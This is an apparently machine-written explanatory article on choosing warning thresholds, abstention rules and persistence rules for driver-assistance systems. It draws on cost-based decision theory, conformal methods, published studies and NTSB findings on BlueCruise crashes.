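Suppose that one two-second window of driving in 10,000 calls for a warning. The system detects 95% of such windows and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. Over 10,000 windows, it gives on average 0.95 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are warranted. For a detection rate d, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate b, the formula is:

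precision = d b / (d b + f (1 − b))

Better detection would hardly raise precision, which would still be 9.1% if the system caught every hazard. To reach 50% precision at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of its original value.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly unwarranted alarms, because collisions are so rare. They identified this as a basic problem for collision warnings.

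A threshold that gives low precision can still be the right one. The driver gets roughly two warnings an hour, and about one every six hours is warranted. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, driving without the system costs 50 units over the 10,000 windows. With the system, the false alarms cost 10 units and the remaining misses cost 2.5, provided the driver always responds to a correct warning in time. If the driver responds to only about a fifth of the correct warnings, the savings are smaller than the cost of the false alarms. Whether 9% precision is acceptable therefore depends mostly on whether drivers keep responding.

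### Correcting for enriched data

Developers rarely have enough ordinary driving to collect many hazards, so they calibrate on enriched data, in which hazards are much more common than on the road. As with the balanced lane-change data, the scores are then too high. The correction is easiest in odds, which are p / (1 − p):

odds on the road = odds from the score × (odds of the road base rate / odds of the data's base rate)

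Suppose 12% of the calibration clips deserve a warning (odds of 0.136), compared with 0.1% of ordinary driving (odds of 0.001). A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.001 / 0.136, or 0.0073. The probability that a warning is warranted is therefore about 0.007, below the 0.02 threshold.

The same formula can convert the threshold instead of the scores. A probability of 0.02 on the road corresponds to a score of about 0.73 on the enriched data. A developer who uses a cut-off of 0.73 on uncorrected scores may therefore be applying the 50-to-1 cost ratio correctly, even though the cut-off looks far too high.

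Elkan proves an equivalent formula and states that it assumes only the base rate changes. Clips that deserve a warning must look the same in the collection as on the road, and so must clips that don't. Enriched collections can easily break this assumption, for example if developers fill them with near misses and confusing scenes. Suppose scores around 0.5 are ten times as common among the collection's harmless clips as among harmless moments on the road. A score of 0.5 would then mean a probability of about 7% on the road, rather than the 0.7% the correction gives, and the system should warn even though the correction alone would keep it silent.

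Some developers build the costs into the training data instead. To make a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 act on a 50-to-1 cost ratio, they would keep only one in 50 of the harmless examples, or give each one a fiftieth of the weight. Elkan argues that this has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. For those methods, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the decisions from the probabilities.

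### Choosing a threshold without stating costs

Many developers avoid naming costs and choose the threshold that optimizes some performance measure. But every threshold t on a calibrated probability implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a threshold chosen without naming costs.

A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

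F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (2 × correct warnings + false alarms + misses)

The F1 formula leaves out correct silences, so a model can't get a high score by staying silent on uneventful roads. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. If a detector can reach an F1 of 0.8, its threshold is 0.4, which implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a weaker detector can only reach 0.2, its threshold is 0.1, which implies that a miss is 9 times as bad. The implied harm of missing a pedestrian depends on how good the detector is, which makes no sense as a judgement about safety. A model with no information at all maximizes F1 by warning all the time.

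Systems with the same F1 can also differ greatly in what the driver experiences. Over 100 hazards, a system that misses 10 and gives 60 false alarms has an F1 of 0.72, as does one that misses 40 and gives about 7 false alarms.

In *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026) used F1 to set thresholds for a model intended for autonomous vehicles. From a road image, the model predicts which of four actions are appropriate, such as slowing down, and which of 21 reasons apply. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on the street images of the BDD-OIA dataset. F1 averaged over images was highest at 0.3 for actions and 0.4 for reasons. The gains over the conventional 0.5 were small, from 71.35 to 71.85 for actions and from 54.06 to 54.77 for reasons. The researchers recommend choosing a threshold between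 0.3 and 0.5 according to the application's priorities. F1 barely changes in that range, so the choice has to depend on the relative harm of the errors, which their search doesn't include.

Other developers choose a point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A popular choice is the point where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. This gives the same score cut-off however rare the hazard is. On a test set that is half hazards, using this cut-off amounts to counting the two errors as equally bad. If 0.1% of windows contain a hazard, it amounts to counting a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and the driver would get far too many alarms.

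The ROC curve is more useful once costs are stated. At a base rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 50, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the detection rate rises by at least two percentage points for every 0.1 points added to the false alarm rate. Only the far left of the curve, where false alarms are very rare, is likely to meet that condition. Models are often ranked by the area under the whole curve, which can therefore be misleading. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an earlier warning that such a summary is worthless when two models' curves cross and the true cost ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing.

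An alarm budget limits the number of alerts per hour, as in TriDrive's operating point of ten. Developers run the model on recordings of ordinary driving and lower the threshold until the model produces the permitted number of alerts. An hour contains 1,800 two-second windows, so a budget of one false alarm an hour allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.056%. Because nearly all alerts in ordinary driving are false, developers can set this threshold without labelling the recordings. For a given model, this threshold also catches as many hazards as the budget permits. But the budget doesn't limit the number of misses. If the resulting threshold is 0.2, the developers have implicitly decided that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm. An average of one alert an hour could also mean none on the motorway and five in town.

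Separate thresholds for different classes or speeds make sense when the harm from a missed warning or a false alarm differs between them. If the harm of a collision grows with the square of the speed and the right threshold at 50 km/h is 0.02, the threshold at 100 km/h should be about 0.005. When the harms are the same, a single threshold is optimal if the probabilities are calibrated in every group, so different thresholds for cars and pedestrians may only be compensating for poor calibration in one of them. Separate thresholds also require enough data for each group, which is a problem for rare classes.

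| Method | What it optimises | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Total harm at the stated costs | Mistakes in the costs, and changes in how drivers respond |
| Best F1 | A balance of precision and detection rate | Correct silences and the relative harm of the errors |
| Largest gap on the ROC curve | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | The base rate and the relative harm of the errors |
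| Alerts per hour | Hazards caught within the budget | How many misses remain and how serious they are |
| Separate thresholds | The chosen measure within each class or speed range | The shortage of data in small groups |

### Error budgets for object detectors

*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that discards doubtful detections, using uncertainty about both an object's label and the position of its box. The method starts from the usual total cost, which is the number of missed objects times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false detections times the cost of a false detection. The researchers describe these costs as "challenging to define", so they let the user set a budget for one kind of error and minimise the other. For example, the user can require the system to keep 95% of the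 correct detections and remove as many false ones as possible, or to remove 95% of the false ones and lose as few correct ones as possible.

The method takes a weighted sum of two measures. One is the entropy of the class scores, which is high when the detector spreads its confidence over several labels. The other is the detector's estimate of the noise in the box coordinates, divided by the size of the box. An optimiser chooses the weights on labelled validation images, and the threshold is set at the point on the ROC curve that meets the budget.

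The researchers trained a small detector, EfficientDet-D0, on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. They also ran the BDD100K version on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. With 95% of correct detections kept, the version that used only these two measures removed these shares of the false ones:

| Dataset | False detections removed |
|---|---|
| KITTI | 71% |
| BDD100K | 38% |
| CODA | 44% |

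Tightening the budget from 95% to 98% roughly halved the number of false detections removed, because the remaining false detections have much the same uncertainty as correct ones. Running the network ten times with random parts switched off added little and took 190 milliseconds per image instead of about 32, which matters for a warning system in a car.

A budget set in percentages can allow a poor trade between false alarms and misses. On KITTI, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues report only about 2 false detections for every 100 correct ones, so per 1,000 correct detections the method would remove about 14 false ones and lose 50 correct ones. BDD100K has about 31 false detections per 100 correct ones, so there the method would remove roughly 120 false ones for the same loss. Neither trade would be worthwhile if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A lost detection isn't always a missed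 warning, since the detector may find the same object in the next frame. But the 95% budget excludes objects that the detector never found.

*Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti and Klein, 2026) varies the threshold with distance. A car that fills 200 × 150 pixels at 10 metres fills about 25 × 18 at 80 metres, and detectors give lower scores to distant objects even when they detect them correctly. A uniform threshold therefore discards many correct detections far from the camera. The method estimates distance from the image and fits a smooth curve of thresholds to validation data. At each distance, the cost-minimising threshold is the lowest score at which the odds that a detection is correct reach C_FA / C_miss, as in the expected-cost rule. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein tested the whole approach, which also includes changes to training, on KITTI and three other datasets.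 In the best case, the adjusted thresholds recovered 95 correct detections for each additional false one, which would be a good trade at almost any plausible cost ratio.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows that limiting only misses can produce many false alarms. The study concerns driverless vehicles, but the same choice of threshold arises for detectors in driver-assistance systems. The researchers allowed a detector to miss 20% of objects and set a separate threshold for each weather condition, using a conformal method, which bounds the expected share of misses. On a collection of bad-weather images, this produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds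 brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user directly set λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The system keeps a detection if its calibrated probability is at least 1 / (1 + λ), so a λ of 50 gives the same threshold of 1/51. A set of decision trees estimates the probability for each box from 68 features, including its score, size, position and overlap with other boxes, so the system doesn't need weather information. The researchers fit the trees on 21,831 labelled frames from BDD100K. They describe the evaluation only as a plan, so the method's advantage over weather-specific thresholds is still unproven.

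## Abstaining and falling back when confidence is low

With a single threshold, the system must either warn or stay silent, even when the evidence barely favours one over the other. Abstaining is worthwhile when it is expected to do less harm than either. This is the basic condition given by Chow's reject rule (1970).

Suppose a model outputs its most probable label with a calibrated confidence of c. If the system accepts the label, it makes an error with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost is (1 − c) C_error. Abstaining costs C_abstain whatever the true label is. The system should therefore accept the label when

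c > 1 − C_abstain / C_error

If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should accept only labels with a confidence above 0.9. With two possible labels, the more probable one always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the system should never abstain if an abstention is more than half as bad as an error.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Chow's basic rule treats all errors alike. For a warning system, abstaining becomes a third option in the expected-cost comparison between a warning, at (1 − p) C_FA, and silence, at p C_miss. The cheapest choice is then:

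- silence if p < C_abstain / C_miss
- a warning if p > 1 − C_abstain / C_FA
- abstention in between

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 50 for a miss and 0.2 for an abstention. The system should stay silent when the estimated probability of a hazard is below 0.004, warn when it is above 0.8 and abstain in between. Without the option to abstain, minimizing the expected penalty would put a single threshold at 0.02. If the penalty for abstaining is more than 0.98, the system should never abstain. A precautionary warning that annoys drivers as much as an ordinary false alarm is therefore useless as a third option.

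A fixed cost is also too simple, because a fallback rarely removes the danger. If the car reports that drowsiness monitoring is unavailable, a drowsy driver is still drowsy. Let a be the nuisance of the fallback and r the share of the harm of a miss that remains despite it. Abstaining then costs a + p r C_miss, and the two thresholds become:

silence below a / ((1 − r) C_miss)

warning above (C_FA − a) / (C_FA + r C_miss)

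With the same costs and a nuisance of 0.2, the thresholds depend heavily on how much harm the fallback prevents:

| Harm the fallback prevents | Silence below | Warning above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| A fifth | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the last row, abstaining is no longer the best choice at any probability. Developers therefore have to choose the fallback before they can calculate the thresholds.

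These formulas assume that p is reliable for the input, but it may not be if the driver wears sunglasses. Chow's rule can also set the threshold of the reliability gate, which estimates how likely the model's label is to be right. With a fixed abstention cost of 0.2, the gate should accept "eyes closed" if that estimate is above 0.8. It should accept "eyes open" only above 0.996, because an error there would be a miss rather than a false alarm.

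### Risk-coverage curves

If developers are unsure how to weigh errors against abstentions, they can compare the trade-offs at every confidence threshold. They sort labelled test outputs by confidence and accept the most confident ones first. They then plot the error rate among the accepted outputs, called the selective risk, against the share of outputs accepted, called the coverage.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. At full coverage, the risk is 10%. If the 800 most confident outputs include 32 errors, the risk at 80% coverage is 4%. If the top 500 include 5 errors, the risk at 50% coverage is 1%. Random abstention would leave the risk at about 10% at any coverage. A perfect ranking would put all the errors last, so the risk would be zero up to 90% coverage.

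As with operating points, recalibration that preserves the ranking doesn't change the curve. To improve the curve, developers need a score that ranks better, such as one that includes image quality.

Two systems at the same point on the risk-coverage curve can still differ in ways that matter to drivers. At 95% coverage, for example, one may abstain for scattered seconds and the other throughout every night drive. The usual curve also gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

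### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A curve measured on one sample may overstate how well the system performs. Several statistical methods account for this by choosing a threshold that provably keeps an error rate within a limit, if their assumptions hold.

Selective classification with guaranteed risk limits the error rate among accepted outputs. Suppose the developers want to be 95% certain that this rate is at most 5%. At one candidate threshold, the model accepts 300 independent calibration examples and gets 8 wrong. The measured error rate is 2.7%, and its upper confidence bound is about 4.8%, so the threshold passes. With 10 errors, the upper bound would be about 5.6%, and the developers would have to try a higher threshold. Even with no errors, they need at least 59 accepted examples. If they test many thresholds, one may pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter.

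Conformal prediction provides a different guarantee, which needs no confidence limit. Suppose developers have recorded 99 cases that called for a warning and want to miss at most 5% of such cases. They sort the scores for those cases and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest, so the system warns at that score or above.

The method assumes that the next warranted case on the road is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%.

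With n recorded cases that warranted a warning and a target miss rate of α, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A 5% target needs at least 19 such cases, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With fewer, the method can meet its target only by warning all the time, which is a serious limitation for rare hazards.

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that come in degrees, such as the share of pedestrians a system misses on a drive. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. If B is the largest possible loss, the threshold must satisfy

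(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For 99 drives, a largest loss of 1 and a target of 5%, the average share missed on the recorded drives can be at most 4/99, or about 4.0%. If each case is either caught or missed, this formula allows four misses among 99 cases, which again gives the fifth-lowest score as the threshold.

### What the guarantee promises

The 5% is an average over many possible sets of calibration cases, and any one set of 99 may give a threshold that is too high or too low. In about nine out of ten such sets, the true miss rate will be between 2% and 9%. With 999 cases and the threshold set at the fiftieth-lowest score, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

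The guarantee is also an average over the cases on the road. Suppose a tenth of the warranted cases occur at night. A system that misses 2% of cases by day and 32% at night has an overall miss rate of 5%. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate for a particular driver or road, and a driver who works nights would face a miss rate well above 5%.

The exchangeability assumption is also hard to satisfy. Successive frames from one drive don't count as separate cases, and cases recorded in summer may not be exchangeable with those recorded in winter. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, which is why Taylor and colleagues' night-time thresholds produced so many.

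*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) adds an abstention threshold to conformal prediction. The method is designed for autonomous systems, but it could also check a driver-assistance camera. The conformal threshold produces a set of plausible labels for each input, and about 90% of these sets should contain the true label. For an eye camera, the set might be "open", "closed" or both. The abstention threshold then identifies inputs on which the model is too uncertain to answer.

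The researchers tested the method on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet1K, and on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes. None of these contains driving scenes. They added artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. These are some of the results from the mildest level to the most severe:

| Test | Sets containing the true label | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
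| CIFAR-100, motion blur | 92% → 77% | 27% → 58% |
| ImageNet1K, rain | 89% → 83% | 53% → 63% |
| ModelNet40, rain | 92% → 75% | 15% → 46% |
| ModelNet40, fog | 92% → 70% | 14% → 25% |

The abstention rate generally rises as conditions get worse, as a reliability gate's should. But the prediction sets contain the true label much less often than intended, probably because the degraded inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. For ModelNet40, the paper's text gives a minimum coverage of 84.5%, but its chart shows values down to 70%.

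The results for fog are particularly worrying because the system answered more often as its answers became less reliable. Between the two most severe levels, the share of sets containing the true label fell from 81% to 70%, and the abstention rate fell from 37.5% to 24.5%.

On ImageNet1K, the model abstained on about half of the images even in the mildest conditions. This may be because Kumar and colleagues chose the abstention threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. As with warnings, this criterion leaves out the harm from each type of error and the base rate, so it does not ensure that a driver would tolerate the resulting number of abstentions.

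### What happens after an abstention

The choice of fallback determines what the driver gets from any of these methods. The main options suit different situations:

| Fallback | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Danger is very unlikely, or another system covers it | Looks the same as an all-clear |
| Precautionary warning | A miss would be severe and the driver can respond at once | Is a false alarm whenever nothing is wrong |
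| "Unavailable" message | The problem lasts long enough for the driver to adapt | Prevents harm only if the driver notices it and compensates |
| Second model | There is time for another check | May be slow, or wrong on the same inputs |
| Recent estimate | The interruption is brief | Soon goes out of date |

Showing the driver nothing when confidence is low is the easiest option to build, but also the easiest for drivers to misread. Yang and colleagues consider it more damaging for a lane-keeping display to wrongly show "detected" than to wrongly show "not detected", because a driver who sees "detected" may keep relying on the system as the car begins to drift.

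Their results suggest that production cars could report their limits more completely. The dashboard symbol flagged 47% of the seconds with poorly visible markings, while low confidence from the independent camera system flagged 80% in the same statistical model. The three manufacturers' cars also differed widely in how often they reported that they could not detect the lane.

An availability message has to last long enough to be useful. Yang and colleagues separate the rate at which the symbol switches to "not detected" from the rate at which it switches back:

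share of time not detected = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

A system that is unavailable for 5% of an hour could have one outage of three minutes or 60 outages of three seconds. The driver can adjust to the long outage but may not notice many of the short ones. A test that reports only the 5% would rate both patterns as equal.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes a way to make an automated driving system's silent failures visible without a message. Coloured boxes and labels over the view of the road mark the objects the system has detected, and another overlay shows the planned manoeuvre. If the planned path crosses a pedestrian who has no box, the driver can infer that the system has missed the pedestrian. The designers left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers. In the trials of silent failures, these overlays were the system's only cue, so drivers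 had to notice that a box was missing.

A precautionary warning demands less of the driver's attention, but its wording matters because a specific claim such as "pedestrian ahead" may be false when the camera is unsure. "Check the road ahead" is still appropriate, but it becomes less informative the more often the system uses it.

Software can also fall back on a recent estimate. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that, when confidence drops, uses a recent lane estimate with higher confidence and slows the car. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, so an old estimate is useful only briefly. A system that only warns the driver can't slow the car to gain time.

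A second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first and answers in time. Even a much larger model is not guaranteed to do either.

### A driver monitor that can abstain

Qiu and colleagues tested several of these fallbacks together in a driver monitor, where a gate checks a fast model's estimate of whether the driver is under high or low demand. They first trained the gate to predict whether the fast model's answer was correct, giving more weight to serious errors. They then tried different thresholds and fallbacks on separate calibration data and kept the combination that scored best overall. The score adds points for accepted correct answers and subtracts penalties for errors, abstentions and delay. The largest error penalty is for accepting an estimate of low demand when demand is high.

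When the gate rejects an answer, the system has three possible fallbacks. It can warn the driver as a precaution, use the answer of a slow vision-language model, or accept the fast answer only if the slow model agrees. These are the results on the test data, with the gate's figures averaged over four training runs:

| | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
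| High demand accepted as low | 17.4% | 21.0% | 5.3% |
| High demand, answer withheld | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| High demand, missed or withheld | 17.4% | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Average time per answer | 3 ms | 8.6 s | 90 ms |

The slow model is a poor fallback. It missed more high-demand cases than the fast model, and its other published figures imply that it labelled about nine out of ten low-demand cases as high-demand. At 100 km/h, the car would travel about 240 metres while waiting for its answer. Three of the four gates never used the slow model, and the fourth used it on 4% of inputs.

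The gate does more than reduce coverage. At the same 84% coverage, random abstention left 14.7% of high-demand cases accepted as low, while a plain confidence threshold left 10.3%. Random abstention improves on 17.4% only because the percentage is taken over all high-demand cases, including those the system withholds. It wouldn't reduce selective risk, which counts only accepted outputs.

The share of high-demand cases that the system missed or withheld stayed at about 18%. If the fallback is silence, the driver gets no more help than without the gate. If the fallback is a precautionary warning, only about 5% of high-demand cases get no response. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on what the abstention triggers and whether that response helps the driver.

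The published rates for one of the runs, which never used the slow model, make it possible to reconstruct the number of cases of each kind:

| | Accepted as high | Accepted as low | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand (3,788 cases) | 3,111 | 200 | 477 |
| Low demand (466 cases) | 3 | 276 | 187 |

Without the gate, the fast model mislabelled 658 high-demand cases as low. The gate withheld 458 of those errors and only 19 correct "high" answers. But it also withheld the model's answers in 187 of the 466 low-demand cases, or 40%. If the fallback were a precautionary warning, drivers would get an unnecessary warning in all 187 cases.

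The test data also make "low" an unusually unreliable answer. Demand is high in 89% of the cases, so 59% of the fast model's "low" answers are wrong. Nearly all the answers the gate withheld were "low", but of the 476 "low" answers it accepted, 200 (42%) were still wrong.

This may explain part of the advantage over plain confidence, which applied the same threshold to both labels. The gate's training favored being stricter with "low". Under the asymmetric version of Chow's rule, a plain confidence score can also be stricter with one label if each label has its own threshold. The comparison at matched coverage doesn't include a plain confidence gate with separate thresholds, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the trained gate's additional inputs.

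High demand might be much rarer in ordinary driving. If it occurred in 10% of cases and the error and abstention rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 cases the gate would withhold about 13 answers for drivers under high demand and 361 for drivers under low demand. Only about 3% of the precautionary warnings would be warranted, and the developers would need to choose a new threshold.

The paper also includes a chart of outcomes for a different version of the gate, the "current-evidence" gate, which had 95.5% coverage and accepted 7.2% of high-demand cases as low. Of the 466 low-demand cases, 131 were labelled high, up from 3 with the fast model alone, and the gate withheld its answer in another 47, for a combined 38%. A gate that only accepts or withholds answers can't turn "low" into "high", so some of the "high" labels must have come from the slow model or from a differently trained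 fast model.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to predict the fast model's errors several steps ahead. Adding these predictions to the current-evidence gate reduced the share of high-demand cases accepted as low from 7.2% to 5.1%. However, the share missed or withheld rose from 11.0% to 11.4%, and the thresholds drifted between groups of drivers and scenarios.

It is unclear how much the system learned about the drivers themselves. The labels of high and low demand depend on the driving scenario, and a simple model that knew only the scenario had a balanced accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 91.0% for the fast model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of high-demand and low-demand cases a model gets right. In another test, when the researchers replaced the heart-rate and skin-conductance data with zeros, the share of high-demand cases that one version of the model missed fell from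 15.2% to 8.4%. A gate that always abstains when these signals are missing could therefore withhold answers that are better than usual.

### Uncertainty in lane keeping

The case for doing nothing when confidence is low is stronger for a lane-keeping system that steers the car than for a warning system, because unwanted steering is more intrusive than a chime. In *Prediction-Uncertainty-Aware Threat Detection for ADAS*, Dahl, Rodrigues de Campos and Fredriksson (2023) built the prediction's uncertainty into the decision to intervene. They compared four versions of the decision logic, each with five learned prediction models.

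A lane-keeping system predicts how the car will move relative to the lane markings and intervenes if an unintended departure seems imminent. Some models also estimate how uncertain their prediction is. An ensemble, for example, consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. If their predictions vary widely, the input may be noisy or unlike the training data, and the decision logic can block the intervention.

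Dahl (2023), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models and Threat Detection for Lane-Keeping Assistance*, explains why abstaining when confidence is low matters to drivers. A driver must be able to override the steering, so a lane-keeping system can use only limited force and has to start early. Dahl recommends predicting 1 to 1.75 seconds ahead. Predictions become harder as this interval grows, and false interventions annoy drivers. Dahl cites a survey in which 35% of US vehicle users had switched off their lane-keeping system or did not use it.

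The research used recordings from 3,150 hours of driving, which Volvo Cars collected in 2013 with the assistance functions switched off. Dahl reports that uncertainty estimates significantly affected performance when the input data contained anomalies. The best decision logic differed between predictions one second ahead and two seconds ahead. With carefully chosen input signals, simple feed-forward networks could perform as well as more complex recurrent and Bayesian models.

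Each added condition also brings another threshold to tune. Developers have to decide how close to the line the predicted position must be and how much uncertainty to tolerate. A strict limit on uncertainty prevents false interventions, but it can block a correct one when the driver is drifting out of the lane and the camera image is poor.

Uncertainty can be a reason to warn. Suppose a model predicts that the car will stay 15 centimetres inside the line, with errors that follow a bell curve. The probability of crossing the line is about 0.1% if the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, and about 35% if it is 40 centimetres. A warning system with a threshold of 2% should stay silent in the first case and warn in the second. A system that acts only on predictions with low uncertainty would stay silent in both. That may be sensible for automatic steering, but a chime could still help a driver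 who is about to cross the line.

*CARPAL* (2020) describes a similarly cautious rule for a system that can take over from the driver. The system estimates how well the driver's likely path and a backup plan would turn out, and how uncertain each estimate is. It intervenes only if the driver's path looks worse and both uncertainties are below their thresholds. The designers justify this by arguing that people accept human errors more readily than errors by an automated system. The rule has only two outcomes, so the system leaves the driver in control when it is too uncertain to intervene. The designers leave a three-outcome rule to future work.

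## Persistence rules, suppression and the delay they cost

A system that scores 30 camera frames a second produces 108,000 scores an hour. If 1% of them are wrong, a system that reacted to each score separately would make about a thousand errors an hour. Developers therefore design the system to combine scores over time before it warns the driver, which leaves the driver less time to respond.

### Fifteen frames in a row

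Giudici and Vilone's *Model agnostic calibration of image classifiers* describes a microsleep detector with a simple persistence rule. A neural network estimates the probability that the driver's eyes are closed in each frame, and the system labels the eyes closed if that probability is above 80%. The system counts a microsleep as starting after 15 consecutive frames with closed eyes, a number that a car manufacturer required, and as ending at the first frame with open eyes.

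At an assumed 30 frames a second, the 15-frame rule delays a warning by half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. The longest normal blinks last 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames, so they don't quite trigger a warning. The researchers' test videos ran at 25 frames a second, which raises the delay to 0.6 seconds and the distance to 17 metres. At 60 frames a second the delay would fall to a quarter of a second, and long blinks would trigger warnings. Setting the rule in seconds instead of frames avoids this problem.

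The 80% threshold maximised the network's accuracy on recordings from a driving simulator. If the network's scores had been calibrated, accuracy would have peaked at a threshold of 50%, which suggests that its scores for closed eyes were too high.

A consecutive-frame rule also turns a small miss rate per frame into a large miss rate per eye closure. In one set of published results, the network recognised 97% of closed-eye frames. If its misses were independent, it would recognise all 15 frames of a half-second closure only 63% of the time. A one-second closure gives it more opportunities to recognise 15 frames in a row, which raises the chance of a warning to 92%, but some of those warnings come late.

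The detector found only 87 of 185 microsleeps in 21 night-time videos of drivers in real cars. Giudici and Vilone blame their labels, which marked eyes as closed when the eye aspect ratio fell below 0.20 and so included some that were partly open. They expect a lower cut-off to fix this but report no results with one.

### What a single frame can erase

The detector registers a microsleep after 15 consecutive closed-eye frames and ends it after a single open-eye frame. If the network misreads the tenth frame as open, the count returns to zero and the warning comes at frame 25 instead of frame 15.

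A misread frame delays a moving average less. Suppose the score jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 when the eyes close, and the system warns when the average of the last 15 scores reaches 0.8. It warns after 13 frames, or 14 if one is misread. A 12-frame blink raises the average to 0.77, just below the threshold. A longer window smooths the score more but delays the warning much longer. With a ten-second window, the average would take 8.3 seconds to reach 0.8, and a car at 100 km/h would cover 231 metres in that time.

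Scores that hover around the threshold can also switch a warning on and off repeatedly. With a single threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.82, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.77 in successive frames start the warning twice. Hysteresis prevents this by using a higher threshold to start the warning than to stop it. With an upper threshold of 0.8 and a lower one of 0.6, the same scores start the warning once and keep it on. Hysteresis doesn't delay the start, but the warning may stay on after the danger has passed.

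A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 shows how a timer that resets too easily can defeat a persistence rule. The car, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. Its driver monitor gives an alert after the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

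In the five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He spent the rest of the time looking at the central screen, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds. The monitor classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

His eyes were off the road for at least 92% of those five seconds, so a moving average with an 80% threshold would have detected the pattern. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to add warnings for short glances that accumulate over a longer period, and asked the US regulator to require them.

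### Errors that last

Persistence rules work well against errors that are independent from frame to frame. If the system classifies open eyes as closed in 1% of frames, the probability of 15 such errors in a row is 0.01^15, or 10^−30.

Real errors tend to come in bursts. Kılınç and colleagues, whose lane-change model has to cope with missing sensor data, simulate gaps that last one second on average. The table applies the same burst model to an eye camera at 30 frames a second, with 1% of frames wrong in both cases:

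| Closed frames required | Delay | Distance at 100 km/h | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 1 m | 1,069 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.1 | 34 |
| 15 | 0.5 s | 14 m | practically none | 22 |
| 60 | 2 s | 56 m | practically none | 5 |

A three-frame rule would be enough if errors were independent, apart from the need to filter out blinks, but when errors come in bursts, even a two-second rule leaves five false alarms an hour. If the sun reflects off a driver's glasses for 36 seconds on a straight road, the wrong frames also make up 1% of an hour, but they are all consecutive, so no persistence rule short enough to be useful would prevent the false alarm.

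Lasting errors can also hide a real danger. In a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, the monitor recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone, and the NTSB concluded that the monitor couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it. More frames from the same camera would have repeated the error.

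Assuming that frames are independent can also distort the confidence shown to the driver. Before the run of closed-eye frames is complete, Giudici and Vilone's detector estimates the probability of a microsleep by raising the probability of closed eyes to the power of the number of frames still missing. If that probability is 0.9 and 12 frames are missing after three closed ones, the estimate is 0.9^12, or 0.28. This is probably too low, because closed eyes tend to stay closed.

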